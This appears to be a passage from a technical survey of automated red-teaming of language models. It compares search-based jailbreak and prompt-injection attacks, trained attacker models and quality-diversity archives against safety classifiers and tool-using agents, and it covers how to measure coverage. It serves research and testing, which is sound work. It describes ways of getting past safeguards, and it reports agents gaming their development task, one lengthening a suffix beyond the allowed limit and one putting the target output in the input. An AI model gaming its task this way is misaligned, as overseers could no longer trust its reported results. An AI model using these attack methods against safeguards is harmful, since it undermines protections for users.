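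The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single request. The researchers then tested them on 40 new requests, with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each attack. The best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of the requests. The best published algorithm, which was derived from GCG, succeeded on 47.5%.

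The published algorithm fitted the single development request almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02, but its loss on the new requests was 0.91. The agent's best algorithm had a loss of 0.13 on the development request and 0.23 on the new ones. Judging the two by the development request alone would have put the published algorithm first.

In the second test, the agents developed algorithms that forced three small open models to output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist such attacks and had not been used in development. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the strongest published algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after the researchers had tuned it.

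The comparison is unusually fair because Optuna, a Bayesian tuner that chooses settings by predicting which will work best, ran for 100 trials on each of 25 published algorithms. The agent had 100 trials in total. It beat the best tuned algorithm by its sixth trial and eventually reached a loss ten times lower. Both sides had the same compute for each attack, not counting the compute the agent used to think and write code.

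The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings. They did much worse without the library. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

Automated design also needs supervision. After running out of real improvements, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the allowed limit and tried many random seeds, which lowered the development loss but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a loophole in the random-token task by placing the target output in the input. The researchers set that version aside, and it did worse than the tuned algorithms on the prompt-injection test.

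Panfilov and colleagues compared search algorithms only with one another, not with language-model attackers. But recombining known parts produced a large improvement, which suggests that default versions of GCG understate what search can do. A language-model attacker that beats untuned GCG may therefore have beaten only a weak version of it. Similarly, beam search's failure against Gemini may not mean that search fails against models trained to resist injection, since a better search broke Meta-SecAlign every time, and that model had also been trained to resist it.

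The Meta-SecAlign test was also easier than the Gemini one because the algorithms had full access to the weights and the target only had to output one specified word. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model with AutoInject, a trained attacker that had no access to the weights. The model had to carry out real tool calls on some of the hardest tasks in the benchmark, and AutoInject succeeded in 21.9% of cases. The difference between 21.9% and 100% does not show which method is better, because the access, tasks and compute all differed.

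### Search and a trained attacker with the same budget

Chen and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between search and a trained language model, allowing each method 260 runs of the target per goal. AutoInject uses a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write suffixes of up to 30 tokens, and trains it separately on each goal by reinforcement learning.

Another model compares each new suffix with the best one so far, which gives the attacker something to learn from while every attempt is failing. The probability that this model picks the new suffix becomes part of the reward, counting heavily at first and less as the budget runs down. Two failed suffixes with probabilities of 70% and 20% therefore get different rewards, and training can favour the first.

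The figures below are for AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5-nano as the target.

| Method, with 260 runs per goal | ASR by goals |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, with the small language model proposing changes | 13.9% |
| Random changes to the best suffix so far | 16.0% |
| The small language model, without training | 19.4% |
| The small language model, trained on each goal | 36.6% |

Training nearly doubled the success rate of the same language model. Without it, the model did only slightly better than random changes.

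The advantage was much smaller on easier targets. Against the open model Qwen3-4B, the trained attacker succeeded on 42.5% of goals and evolutionary search on 40%, and against Gemma 3 4B both reached 35%. Across the full benchmark, the trained attacker's lead over random changes was also small against GPT-4.1-nano (48% to 45%), but larger against Gemini 2.5 Flash (58% to 34%) and GPT-5-nano (11.5% to 4.8%). When a target fails often, almost any method will find a working suffix within 260 runs, so the choice of method has little effect.

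This is the best evidence that a trained attacker can beat search on the same budget, even when that budget includes the attacker's training runs. But Chen and colleagues designed the winning method, and they had to write their own version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search because its code was not public. Compared with the original, their version used a far weaker model and about a third as many runs, and it had no access to the target's full output. Both methods used the same small model, which is fair in one sense but may hurt evolutionary search more, because that method relies on good proposals and cannot improve the model that makes them.

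The trained attacker's suffixes were not always natural language either. One family of suffixes consisted of nonsensical strings built around a repeated religious word, and one of them worked on 70 of 949 test cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect these strings came from the examples in the attacker's instructions. Training can therefore lead a language model towards the kind of string that discrete search finds, so a tester who needs natural text has to check that the suffixes are natural, whichever attacker they use.

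Two other comparisons from 2026 also fixed a budget. The first, *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers), gave three attacks 500 iterations per goal against Llama 3.1 8B. A gradient-guided search was largely ineffective. GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly alters prompts from a shared pool, gave the best results for the resources it used. PAPILLON needed no ready-made templates but used considerably more resources because it tailored its changes to each goal. The study is limited evidence because it covered only 18 goals and one target. The attacks also may not have used equal compute, since one iteration of a gradient-guided search may evaluate hundreds of candidates.

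In the second, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same untrained language-model attacker. One made independent attempts, while the other read the result of each attempt before making the next. At equal numbers of target runs, the attacker that read its results succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of runs increased. Two differences may explain why Hu and colleagues found instead that independent sampling beat PAIR. Their sampling method used stand-in models to pick the most promising requests, so its attempts were far from a random sample. The attacker in the OpenAI test could also edit its attacks as files and see how the target had acted, which is richer feedback than PAIR gets. Whether refinement works better than independent attempts may depend on how much the attacker can learn from a failed attempt.

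### When training an attacker pays for itself

AutoInject starts its training again for every goal, but most trained attackers learn once and then attack many goals. Suppose training takes *T* runs of the target and each later goal takes *t* runs, while a search that learns nothing takes *s* runs per goal. For *n* goals, the trained attacker needs *T* + *tn* runs and the search needs *sn*. The two totals are equal when

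*n* = *T* / (*s* − *t*)

As an illustration, if training an attacker takes 32,000 runs, and each goal then takes 10 runs with the trained attacker or 250 with search, the two methods need the same number of runs at 32,000 / 240, or about 133 goals. For 50 goals, the trained attacker would need 32,500 runs and search would need 12,500. For 1,000 goals, the trained attacker would need 42,000 and search would need 250,000.

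This calculation assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If the trained attacker achieves a share *a* of the goals and the search achieves a share *b*, the cost per goal achieved is the better measure, and the break-even point becomes

*n* = *T* / (*s* × *a*/*b* − *t*)

If the trained attacker achieves 50% of goals and the search 80%, the break-even point rises from 133 goals to about 219. If the attacker achieves 80% and the search 50%, it falls to about 82. Cost per goal achieved doesn't account for which failures each method finds, and a tester may be willing to pay more for those that only one method finds.

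Each run with the trained attacker may also take more compute than a search evaluation, because a language model has to write the attack and the target has to give a full reply. If it takes five times as much, training uses the compute of 160,000 search evaluations and each later goal uses that of 50, so the break-even point is 800 goals.

Changes to the target model matter even more. If a developer tests five successive versions of a model on 100 goals each, search needs 125,000 runs in total. An attacker trained once and reused on every version needs 37,000, but one retrained from scratch for each version needs 165,000. The saving depends on how well the attacker works on versions it was not trained against.

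It also depends on how similar the new goals are to those used in training. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attacker described earlier, on 114 banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target. They then tested it on eight tasks, and it succeeded on the two from banking but failed on the six from other fields. For a tester with goals like those six, the training runs would have been wasted, so only goals reasonably close to the training tasks should count towards *n*.

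Search can also reuse earlier work by starting from a suffix that worked on another request. If this reduces search from 250 runs per goal to 50, the trained attacker breaks even only after 800 goals.

Designing a better algorithm is also a one-time effort. In each run against the safeguard model, Panfilov and colleagues used at most 10¹⁵ FLOPs on each of about 100 trials, or about 10¹⁷ in total. They later allowed three times as much for a single attack, so the better algorithm made up for the compute used to design it almost immediately, not counting what it took to run the agent.

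GPT-Red is at the other extreme, with a very large training run. An outside evaluator with a few hundred goals could not justify that cost, but OpenAI can spread it over far more attacks because it uses GPT-Red both to test its models and to generate training data for them.

### Choosing between them

A tester can also combine the methods, starting with attacks that need few resources and saving more demanding ones for the goals that remain. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, a program uses the results so far to choose the next attack from a fixed library. Bayesian red teaming chooses among individual messages in a similar way.

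If the budget allows only one approach, the choice depends on the conditions in the table. Access and earlier training can favor different approaches, as they did for Meta-SecAlign, where full access to the weights was enough to overcome training against injection.

| Condition | Favours search over tokens | Favours a language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Density of feedback | A numerical score improves steadily as the attack gets closer, as the probability of an agreeing first word often does | Nearly every attempt scores zero, but the target's replies or a second model's comparisons show which failures came closer |
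| Access | The tester has the weights, or probabilities that predict success | The tester sees only output text |
| Number of goals | There are few goals, they have little in common, or the target will soon change too much to reuse a trained attacker | There are many similar goals, enough to pass the break-even point for training |
| Need for natural text | Any string counts as a valid attack, and the target reads it unaltered | The attack must pass as ordinary writing, or another model paraphrases it first |
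| The target's earlier training | The target has had little training against optimised strings | The target has learned to ignore random tokens but still follows some planted instructions in prose |

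## Keeping an archive of different attacks

Tava's trained attacker settled on one opening even though attacks with other openings still worked about half the time. A search that keeps only its highest-scoring attacks can narrow in the same way, because a near copy of the best attack usually scores almost as well. Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting attacks into kinds and keeping the best one of each kind, even if it is weak.

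### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

The idea comes from evolutionary computing. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a score measuring progress towards a goal can steer a search away from that goal, a problem known as deception. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end beside the exit, because leaving the dead end first takes it further away. Random token search had a similar problem with Gemma 7B, which often gave the agreeing first word that the score rewarded and then refused.

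Novelty search ignores the goal altogether. It keeps a record of past behaviours and rewards a new behaviour *x* for its average distance from the *k* most similar ones, *μ*₁ to *μₖ*:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

If the three nearest earlier behaviours are at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the novelty score is the average of these, 4. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than a search guided by the goal at getting through mazes and making a two-legged robot walk.

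A tester needs attacks that differ from one another and also come close to causing a failure. Searching for novelty alone works in a maze, which has a limited number of places to go, so a robot that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the exit. But there is an endless supply of new, harmless questions that a chatbot can answer, so the same kind of search may never find a failure.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is the quality-diversity algorithm that most attack research builds on. The tester chooses descriptors, the features that distinguish kinds of attack, and divides each into categories. Each combination of categories is a cell in a grid called the archive, and each cell holds at most one attack.

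1. Put some initial attacks into their cells.
2. Pick a stored attack at random.
3. Change it to make a new attack.
4. Run the target on the new attack, score the reply, and work out which cell the attack belongs in.
5. If the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, store the new attack there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell. Suppose a tester uses three risk categories (fraud, hacking and privacy) and three attack styles (role play, misspellings and false authority), and scores each attack from 0 to 1. The archive starts with fraud by role play at 0.6, hacking by misspellings at 0.3, and privacy by false authority at 0.2. Four updates might go like this.

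| Update | Parent | New attack | Score | Cell's occupant | Result | Cells filled | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Fraud, role play | Hacking, role play | 0.4 | None | Stored | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Hacking, role play | Fraud, role play | 0.55 | 0.6 | Discarded | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Fraud, role play | Privacy, misspellings | 0.1 | None | Stored | 5 | 1.6 |
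| 4 | Privacy, misspellings | Hacking, misspellings | 0.7 | 0.3 | Replaces occupant | 5 | 2.0 |

The archive now looks like this.

| | Role play | Misspellings | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | Empty | Empty |
| Hacking | 0.4 | 0.7 | Empty |
| Privacy | Empty | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The search discarded an attack that scored 0.55 and then stored one that scored 0.1. A search that kept the five best attacks of any kind would have kept the first and discarded the second. It would then not have had the 0.1 attack, which the actual search changed in update 4 to produce the strongest attack.

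*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) lists the field's usual measures as the share of cells filled, the highest score, and the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores in the archive. Here they are 56%, 0.7 and 2.0. The QD-score can mislead, because nine attacks scoring 0.3 each would total 2.7 even if none caused a real failure. A filled cell also may not mean that testers have covered that kind of failure.

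### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and two British universities, was the first major use of MAP-Elites against language models. It uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. To fill a cell, Llama 2 70B takes a stored attack and rewrites it first for the cell's risk category and then for its attack style, following handwritten examples.

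The original algorithm sorts each attack into a cell after creating it. Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier to do the sorting, stops the language model from neglecting whole categories, and lets the search favour cells whose current attacks are weak. Samvelyan and colleagues rate each cell by the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns to the reply being unsafe. With exponential weighting at their temperature of 0.1, the search would pick a cell rated 0.2 about 1,100 times as often as one rated 0.9. However, an attack can end up in the wrong cell if the model ignores its instructions.

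A second copy of Llama 2 70B serves as judge. It compares the target's replies to the new attack and to the attack already in the cell, and picks the more harmful reply. The method takes a majority vote over several comparisons and swaps the order of the replies, since language models can favour whichever comes first.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archive's cells held an attack that GPT-4 classified as successful when the target was Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and 98% did when it was Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B. The share of all attempts that succeeded would be much lower, because the search discards most of what it tries. With 16 to 32 attacks per round, 2,000 rounds produce 32,000 to 64,000 candidates for 100 cells.

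Samvelyan and colleagues tested the comparison-based judge by replacing it with Llama Guard's score. The search's success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's errors. The search also rarely changed the archive once the scores reached their maximum. A judge that compares two replies can still choose the more harmful one when both count as unsafe.

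Another experiment tested a filter that discards a new attack if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removed about 24% of candidates. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search put nearly the same prompt into many cells. The grid alone did not keep the attacks different because its categories overlap. The same prompt can count as role play about fraud and, after a few changed words, as an appeal to authority about hacking.

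Attacks from the archives also worked on other models, but their success rate depended on which model the search had attacked. With four tries per attack, those found on Llama 3 8B succeeded 82% of the time against Mistral 7B and 66% against GPT-4o, while those found on Mistral succeeded only 10% of the time against Llama 3. A tester who can build only one archive should therefore build it against the most resistant model available.

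*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. The original Rainbow Teaming study also fine-tuned a model on the archived attacks to make it more resistant.

### Keeping more than one attack per cell

Rainbow Teaming keeps one attack per cell, so a 100-cell grid can return at most 100 attacks. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. Each round, it generates 20 candidates, drops those with similar wording, and scores the rest by the probability that a small version of Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe". It adds every candidate that scores above 0.6 to the matching cell without replacing the attacks already there.

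Scores make this practical because scoring 20 new attacks takes 20 judgements, while comparing each of them with 100 stored attacks would take 2,000. However, Samvelyan and colleagues found that a search can learn to exploit the classifier that produces the scores. Dang and colleagues used a different judge for their final results, but it was a larger model from the same Llama Guard family and may share some of the classifier's errors.

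After 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus had stored an average of 10,418 attacks, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. Most of this difference comes from the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming's archive could hold only 100 attacks. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also tested only the highest-scoring RainbowPlus attack from each cell. In one test, 95.6% of these succeeded, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. Against Gemma 2 9B, the success rates were as far apart as 89.0% and 2.8%.

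These gaps probably overstate the value of the larger archive. If the Rainbow Teaming baseline wrote one candidate per round, as in the basic version of the algorithm, RainbowPlus had up to 20 times as many candidates to choose from. Running times don't resolve this, because RainbowPlus was faster on two targets and slower on the other two. The setup also used a 3-billion-parameter language model to write attacks, far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original study.

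Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with other kinds of attacker on HarmBench. Across 12 models, RainbowPlus achieved 81.1% of goals on average, 3.9 percentage points more than AutoDAN-Turbo. It took 1.45 hours, while AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.5.

### Evolving named strategies

In the systems described so far, a language model rewrites the text of each attack. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) instead evolves a short description of the attack. The description specifies a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding and a persona, and a program assembles the prompt from templates. A mutation might replace role play with a hypothetical scenario, or plain text with a simple cipher. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges.

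With 30 attacks in each of 30 generations, the search filled 36 cells, all within about the first 20 generations. It found different weaknesses in different models. GPT-4o-mini complied most with hypothetical and multi-turn framings in a cipher, while Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with direct requests in the same cipher. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy had the same best score, an ambiguous 0.4, so the search had no basis for choosing which attacks to develop.

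A developer can act on a result like "hypothetical framing plus a cipher" more easily than on a list of thousands of prompts. But there are only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so a tester with 900 attempts could try each pair 25 times. Mitra did not compare the search with this approach.

The scores are also weak evidence of harm, because the judge looked for refusal phrases and every attack used the same generic placeholder instead of a specific harmful request. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the same six strategies and six encodings but replaces length with seven categories of harm, which gives 252 cells. It takes its requests from HarmBench and has a language model judge the replies. A refusal scores 0, a relevant but harmless reply 0.3, and a harmful but off-topic reply 0.7.

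### Letting the kinds emerge during the search

A fixed grid can hold only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. Speciation, another idea from evolutionary computing, groups attacks by similarity as the search finds them. It keeps the groups, or species, partly separate so one successful group doesn't take over the population.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares four ways of grouping attacks into species, combining two measures of similarity with two rules for joining a species. One measure is the distance between sentence embeddings, and the other uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another. Under the leader rule, an attack joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. Under the density rule, it can join by being close to other members, so a chain of neighbours can link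 attacks that have little in common.

Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored the replies. Every version, as well as an evolutionary search without species, made 2,000 attempts in each of ten runs. The table shows medians across the runs.

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species at the end | Average score of the 50 best attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
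| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | None | 0.60 |

All four versions had a higher median than plain evolution, but the runs varied widely. The 95% interval for the difference between the density and leader rules was −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. Both intervals include zero, so ten runs were too few to establish which grouping rule is better.

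The number of species did not predict the quality of the attacks. The version with two species tied for the highest score even though nearly all of its grouped attacks were in one species. Having more species also did not consistently make the best attacks more varied, and they became less varied in every version as the search went on.

The versions differed more clearly in the topics their strongest attacks covered. Embeddings with the density rule and implication with the density rule both had a median score of 0.80. Among attacks scoring at least 0.9, however, the embeddings version produced 21 species led by attacks on 20 different topics. The implication version left 70 attacks outside any species. Those 70 covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were related to a single starting prompt.

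### What the archive itself contributes

Systems like Rainbow Teaming do three things that might help. They tell a language model which category and style of attack to write, give it an earlier attack to work from, and keep weak attacks even when attacks of other kinds are stronger. A tester could do the first without an archive by going through a list of categories and asking for new attacks in each.

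*T-MAP* separates some of these effects. It tests four methods on agents that use tools. GPT-5-mini is the target, and DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the attacks. All four methods use the same grid of eight risk categories by eight attack styles and make 300 attempts in each of five environments, such as email and a file system. The success rate is the share of cells whose best attack got the agent to carry out the whole harmful action.

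| Method | What the attacker model works from | Success rate | Distinct successful tool sequences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | The cell's description | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Refinement within a cell | The cell's own attack and what the agent did | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.30 |
| Evolution across cells | A successful attack from another cell | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| T-MAP | Both attacks, with an analysis of why each worked or failed | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.25 |

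Telling the model which kind of attack to write was therefore not enough. Simple evolution, which borrowed from other cells, succeeded more than three times as often as independent attempts. It also succeeded twice as often as refinement within a cell, even though refinement had feedback on what the agent did and evolution did not. Evolution did far better than refinement for running code (48.4% vs. 3.1%), but worse for email (10.9% vs. 15.6%) and web browsing (3.1% vs. 7.8%).

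Borrowing also made the attacks' wording more alike, as in Rainbow Teaming without its filter. The full T-MAP method had the most varied wording, probably because it passed on both an attack's text and the reasons it had worked. It also recorded which sequences of tool calls had succeeded. These additions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, a larger gain than evolution across cells had made over refinement. However, they required extra language-model calls, so the methods were matched only in the number of attempts on the target.

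Samvelyan and colleagues ran similar tests on Rainbow Teaming. One baseline wrote each attack from scratch for its category and style, and another changed attacks only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method against Llama 2 7B. In a separate test, they searched for trivia questions that the model would answer wrongly. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, with an average score of 0.91. Writing new questions each time filled 90%, with an average score of 0.79, and left gaps mainly among the short questions.

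There is good evidence that reusing earlier attacks helps, but an ordinary evolutionary search also reuses them, without keeping a grid. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared RainbowPlus with plain evolution and with speciation, giving each method seven runs of 1,000 attempts. RainbowPlus had the highest median peak score for toxic replies, but the differences between the methods' peaks were not statistically significant. It raised its best score faster, and its 50 most toxic prompts varied the most in meaning. Speciation produced more separate clusters of similar prompts than RainbowPlus.

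That result is consistent with the idea that an archive adds variety but doesn't find stronger attacks. But seven runs could easily be too few to reveal a real difference in strength. The wider spread might also come from how RainbowPlus changes prompts rather than from its archive. Shelar and Desell point out that RainbowPlus can rewrite whole sentences, while their own method changes prompts more gradually.

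Nasr and colleagues made the closest comparison between archives. Their main version used MAP-Elites, which grouped attacks into cells by length and by how different they were from other attacks, and kept several separate populations. The alternative was a simple evolutionary algorithm that kept all its attacks in one database. MAP-Elites worked better in a few settings, so they used it, without tuning, for the rest of their experiments. They gave no figures for the difference, which fits their view that the choice of algorithm matters little.

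Their goal may partly explain that view. They wanted to show that each defence could fail, which took only one successful attack per scenario. Finding five different attacks with an archive would have counted the same as finding one with a database. The archive may also have had less to add because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks and a critic commented on them.

Work outside AI testing also shows how much the choice of proposing model matters. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) used quality-diversity search to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. One search used a single language model to make changes, while another divided the work among four different models that shared their best programs after each round. With the same total number of model calls, using four models raised the share of archive cells filled from 63.0% to 80.6% and the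 QD-score from 20.46 to 45.90. A tester whose archive stops improving might therefore try adding a second attacker model before redesigning the grid.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of MAP-Elites' defining rule, which keeps a weak attack if it is the best of its kind. A direct test would compare two searches with the same attacker model, the same instructions about category and style, and the same archive size. One would keep the best attack in each cell, and the other would keep the highest-scoring attacks overall. Without such a test, the evidence that the grid adds variety is stronger than the evidence that it finds attacks plain evolution would miss.

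*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out another limit of Rainbow Teaming. The method searches for prompts but does not train the model that writes them. After 2,000 rounds, the archive contains better examples, but the attacker model is no more skilled than it was at the start.

### Stepping stones and single hard goals

A weak attack can be worth keeping because a small change may turn it into a strong one. Samvelyan and colleagues call such attacks stepping stones. For example, a prompt that gets a model to help plan a crime might need only slight changes to get help with hacking. In the trivia test, if a cell was empty, they even stored questions the model had answered correctly, to give the search something there to build on.

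Suppose a strong attack turns up once in 1,000 attempts from most starting points. A weak attack turns up once in 20 attempts, and changing it produces the strong attack once in 20. A search that stores the weak attack and then works only on it needs about 40 attempts on average to find the strong one, compared with 1,000 for a search that discards the weak attack for its low score.

An archive doesn't indicate which weak attack is the useful one. A search that picks parents at random needs about 170 attempts on average with nine cells and about 680 with 100. A larger grid stores more potential stepping stones, but the search returns to each one less often.

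The experiments support building on strong attacks more than building on weak ones. In *T-MAP*, the methods that borrow across cells choose their parents from cells that already hold successful attacks, spreading what works to cells where nothing does yet. Rainbow Teaming picks parents from the whole archive, but its baselines don't show how many of its successes descended from weak attacks. The Core War and trivia results don't show this either.

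Spreading attempts across a grid also leaves fewer for any single goal. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attempts and cares about one goal, and each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of achieving it. Using all the attempts on that goal gives an 86% chance of success. Dividing them equally among 100 cells leaves ten for that goal and a chance of about 2%. Attacks borrowed from other cells would have to raise the probability per attempt to about 18%, 90 times the original, to bring the chance of success back to 86%.

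Dividing the attempts becomes the better choice if the tester cares equally about 100 goals of that difficulty. It then achieves two goals on average, even if nothing learned on one helps with another, whereas spending every attempt on one goal achieves at most one. An archive therefore makes most sense for a survey of many related failures, where an attack that succeeds on one is likely to help with others.

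Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely than simpler ones to produce an attack for one specific behaviour, and that it takes much more computation. They adapted it to a list of 100 specific harmful requests by making the requests part of the grid, with ten attack styles for each. According to Llama Guard, it succeeded on 41 of the requests, while PAIR with the same attacker model succeeded on 11. Under the much stricter classifier that came with the list, their method succeeded on seven and PAIR on one. The budgets were not equal, because the 1,000 attacks in the archive were the best found in a longer search, while PAIR produced 2,000 in total.

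A tester with one hard goal can still use an archive by leaving the goal out of the descriptors. Nasr and colleagues, for example, defined their cells by length and difference. Every attack in their archive pursued the same goal, so the search could keep several approaches without using attempts on other goals.

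## Measuring what the search has covered

Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of failure that testing has found. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail. Testers report other numbers instead, and an attacker can score well on most of them after finding a single weakness.

### Four measures that testers confuse

Suppose two attackers each make 1,000 attempts to plant instructions in an agent's email. Attacker A succeeds 400 times, always by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Attacker B succeeds only 40 times but uses eight strategies. A 40-cell grid sorts the attacks by ten topics and four lengths.

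| Measure | Formula | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | Attempts that the judge counts as successful | 400 | 40 |
| Variety of wording | 1 − (shared words / all different words in the two attacks), averaged over pairs of successes | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Cells filled | Cells with at least one success / all cells | 36/40 = 90% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Strategies found | Number of different strategies among the successes | 1 | 8 |

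A leads on every measure except strategies. Its 400 successes show that the target fails often against this attacker, but fixing one weakness might stop all of them.

A's wording varies because each attack names a different person, file or account. Two attacks of 20 different words each might share only four, so together they contain 36 different words and their distance is 1 − 4/36 ≈ 0.89. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such details dominate comparisons of whole attacks. When RL-Hammer's developers rewarded varied wording, their attacker used the capital-letter and irrelevant-text tricks described earlier.

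A fills most of the grid because the grid sorts attacks by topic and length, which have little to do with how an attack works. If the grid used strategy as a descriptor, all of A's attacks would fall in one row.

Counting strategies can mislead too. If B poses as the user's manager in one attack and as the IT department in another, a tester could count one strategy or two, so B's eight strategies might be counted as five. The count also gives a strategy that worked once the same weight as one that works every time. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about ten of B's 40 successes are mistakes, and a strategy with only one success may not have worked at all.

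### What a filled grid can certify

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines the grid measure in detail. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to reward a model during training, and a model trained on flawed scores can learn to reason badly.

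Each attack edits a correct solution so that its final answer becomes wrong. The attack succeeds if the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, still goes up, and its severity is the amount of the increase. The grid combines five kinds of edit with five edit sizes. An edit can add a confident conclusion, pad the solution with needless checks, state the wrong answer in formal language, change the final number slightly, or repeat the wrong answer. MAP-Elites, which keeps the best attack in each cell, had 45 attempts per problem.

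On a Qwen reward model that averages its step scores, 44 of the edits to 107 problems succeeded. They filled 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest score increase was 0.294. On a reward model from RLHFlow, hundreds of edits succeeded and filled all 25 cells, but the largest increase was only 0.005. The RLHFlow model looks far more vulnerable by cells filled, even though its failures were far less severe, because any increase counted as a success. Requiring an increase above 0.1 cuts the number of problems with a successful edit on the Qwen model from 18 to 4.

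The ten filled cells also overstate how many weaknesses the Qwen model had, since most of the strongest attacks relied on padding. Suppose a solution has four steps that average 0.6, with the worst scoring 0.1. Adding four harmless steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75, even though the bad step remains. Using the lowest step score instead of the average would keep the result at 0.1. When Shihab and Afrin made this change, only one edit succeeded.

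They then replaced the persuasive edits with mechanical ones, such as swapping arithmetic signs or adding empty filler. All 47 successes came from the two kinds of edit that added text, so padding worked without any attempt to persuade. In a later search on half of the problems, all 20 successes came from padding with needless checks. Because the grid also sorts edits by size, that one weakness could fill up to five cells.

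Random edits and a search that went through every cell each filled 12 cells, more than MAP-Elites, while a search for the single most severe edit filled three. A tester with 45 attempts can try all 25 cells, so this comparison is weak evidence about larger grids.

An empty cell is ambiguous as well. The search may have tried it many times without success, or never have reached it. Shihab and Afrin therefore report three fractions of the *M* cells:

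- visited coverage = cells where the search tried at least one valid edit / *M*
- exploit coverage = cells where an edit succeeded / *M*
- repaired coverage = cells with a proven upper limit on severity after further training / *M*

A visited cell with no recorded failures may still contain some. A test of a third reward model found no successful edits in any cell because the code had failed to read the model's scores, so that result was excluded.

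Repaired coverage supports a limited guarantee. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of cells have a proven severity limit of *ε*, and no other cell exceeds *U* after the repair. Then

average severity ≤ *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)*U*

If severity is at most 0.02 in 24 of 25 cells and 0.9 in the last, the average is at most about 0.055. This average assumes that all cells are equally likely to be used, but an attacker who finds the last cell can keep using it and get a severity of 0.9.

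Shihab and Afrin prove that the fraction of cells repaired is not enough on its own to set an upper limit on the severity of the worst remaining cell. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, scaled so that the worst cell has a severity of 1. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 after the search had found and repaired 55% of the cells, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%.

To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how far any possible attack can be from one already tested. If every tested attack has a severity of at most *ε*, then

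worst severity ≤ *ε* + *L* × *r*

Here *r* is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and *L* is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Nobody has established a reliable value for either when attacks are written in ordinary language. For the Qwen model, Shihab and Afrin put rough values into the formula and got 0.48 after testing 20 cells and 0.02 after testing all 25. They don't treat 0.02 as a guarantee, because they measured distances between cells rather than between edits, and two edits in one cell can be very different.

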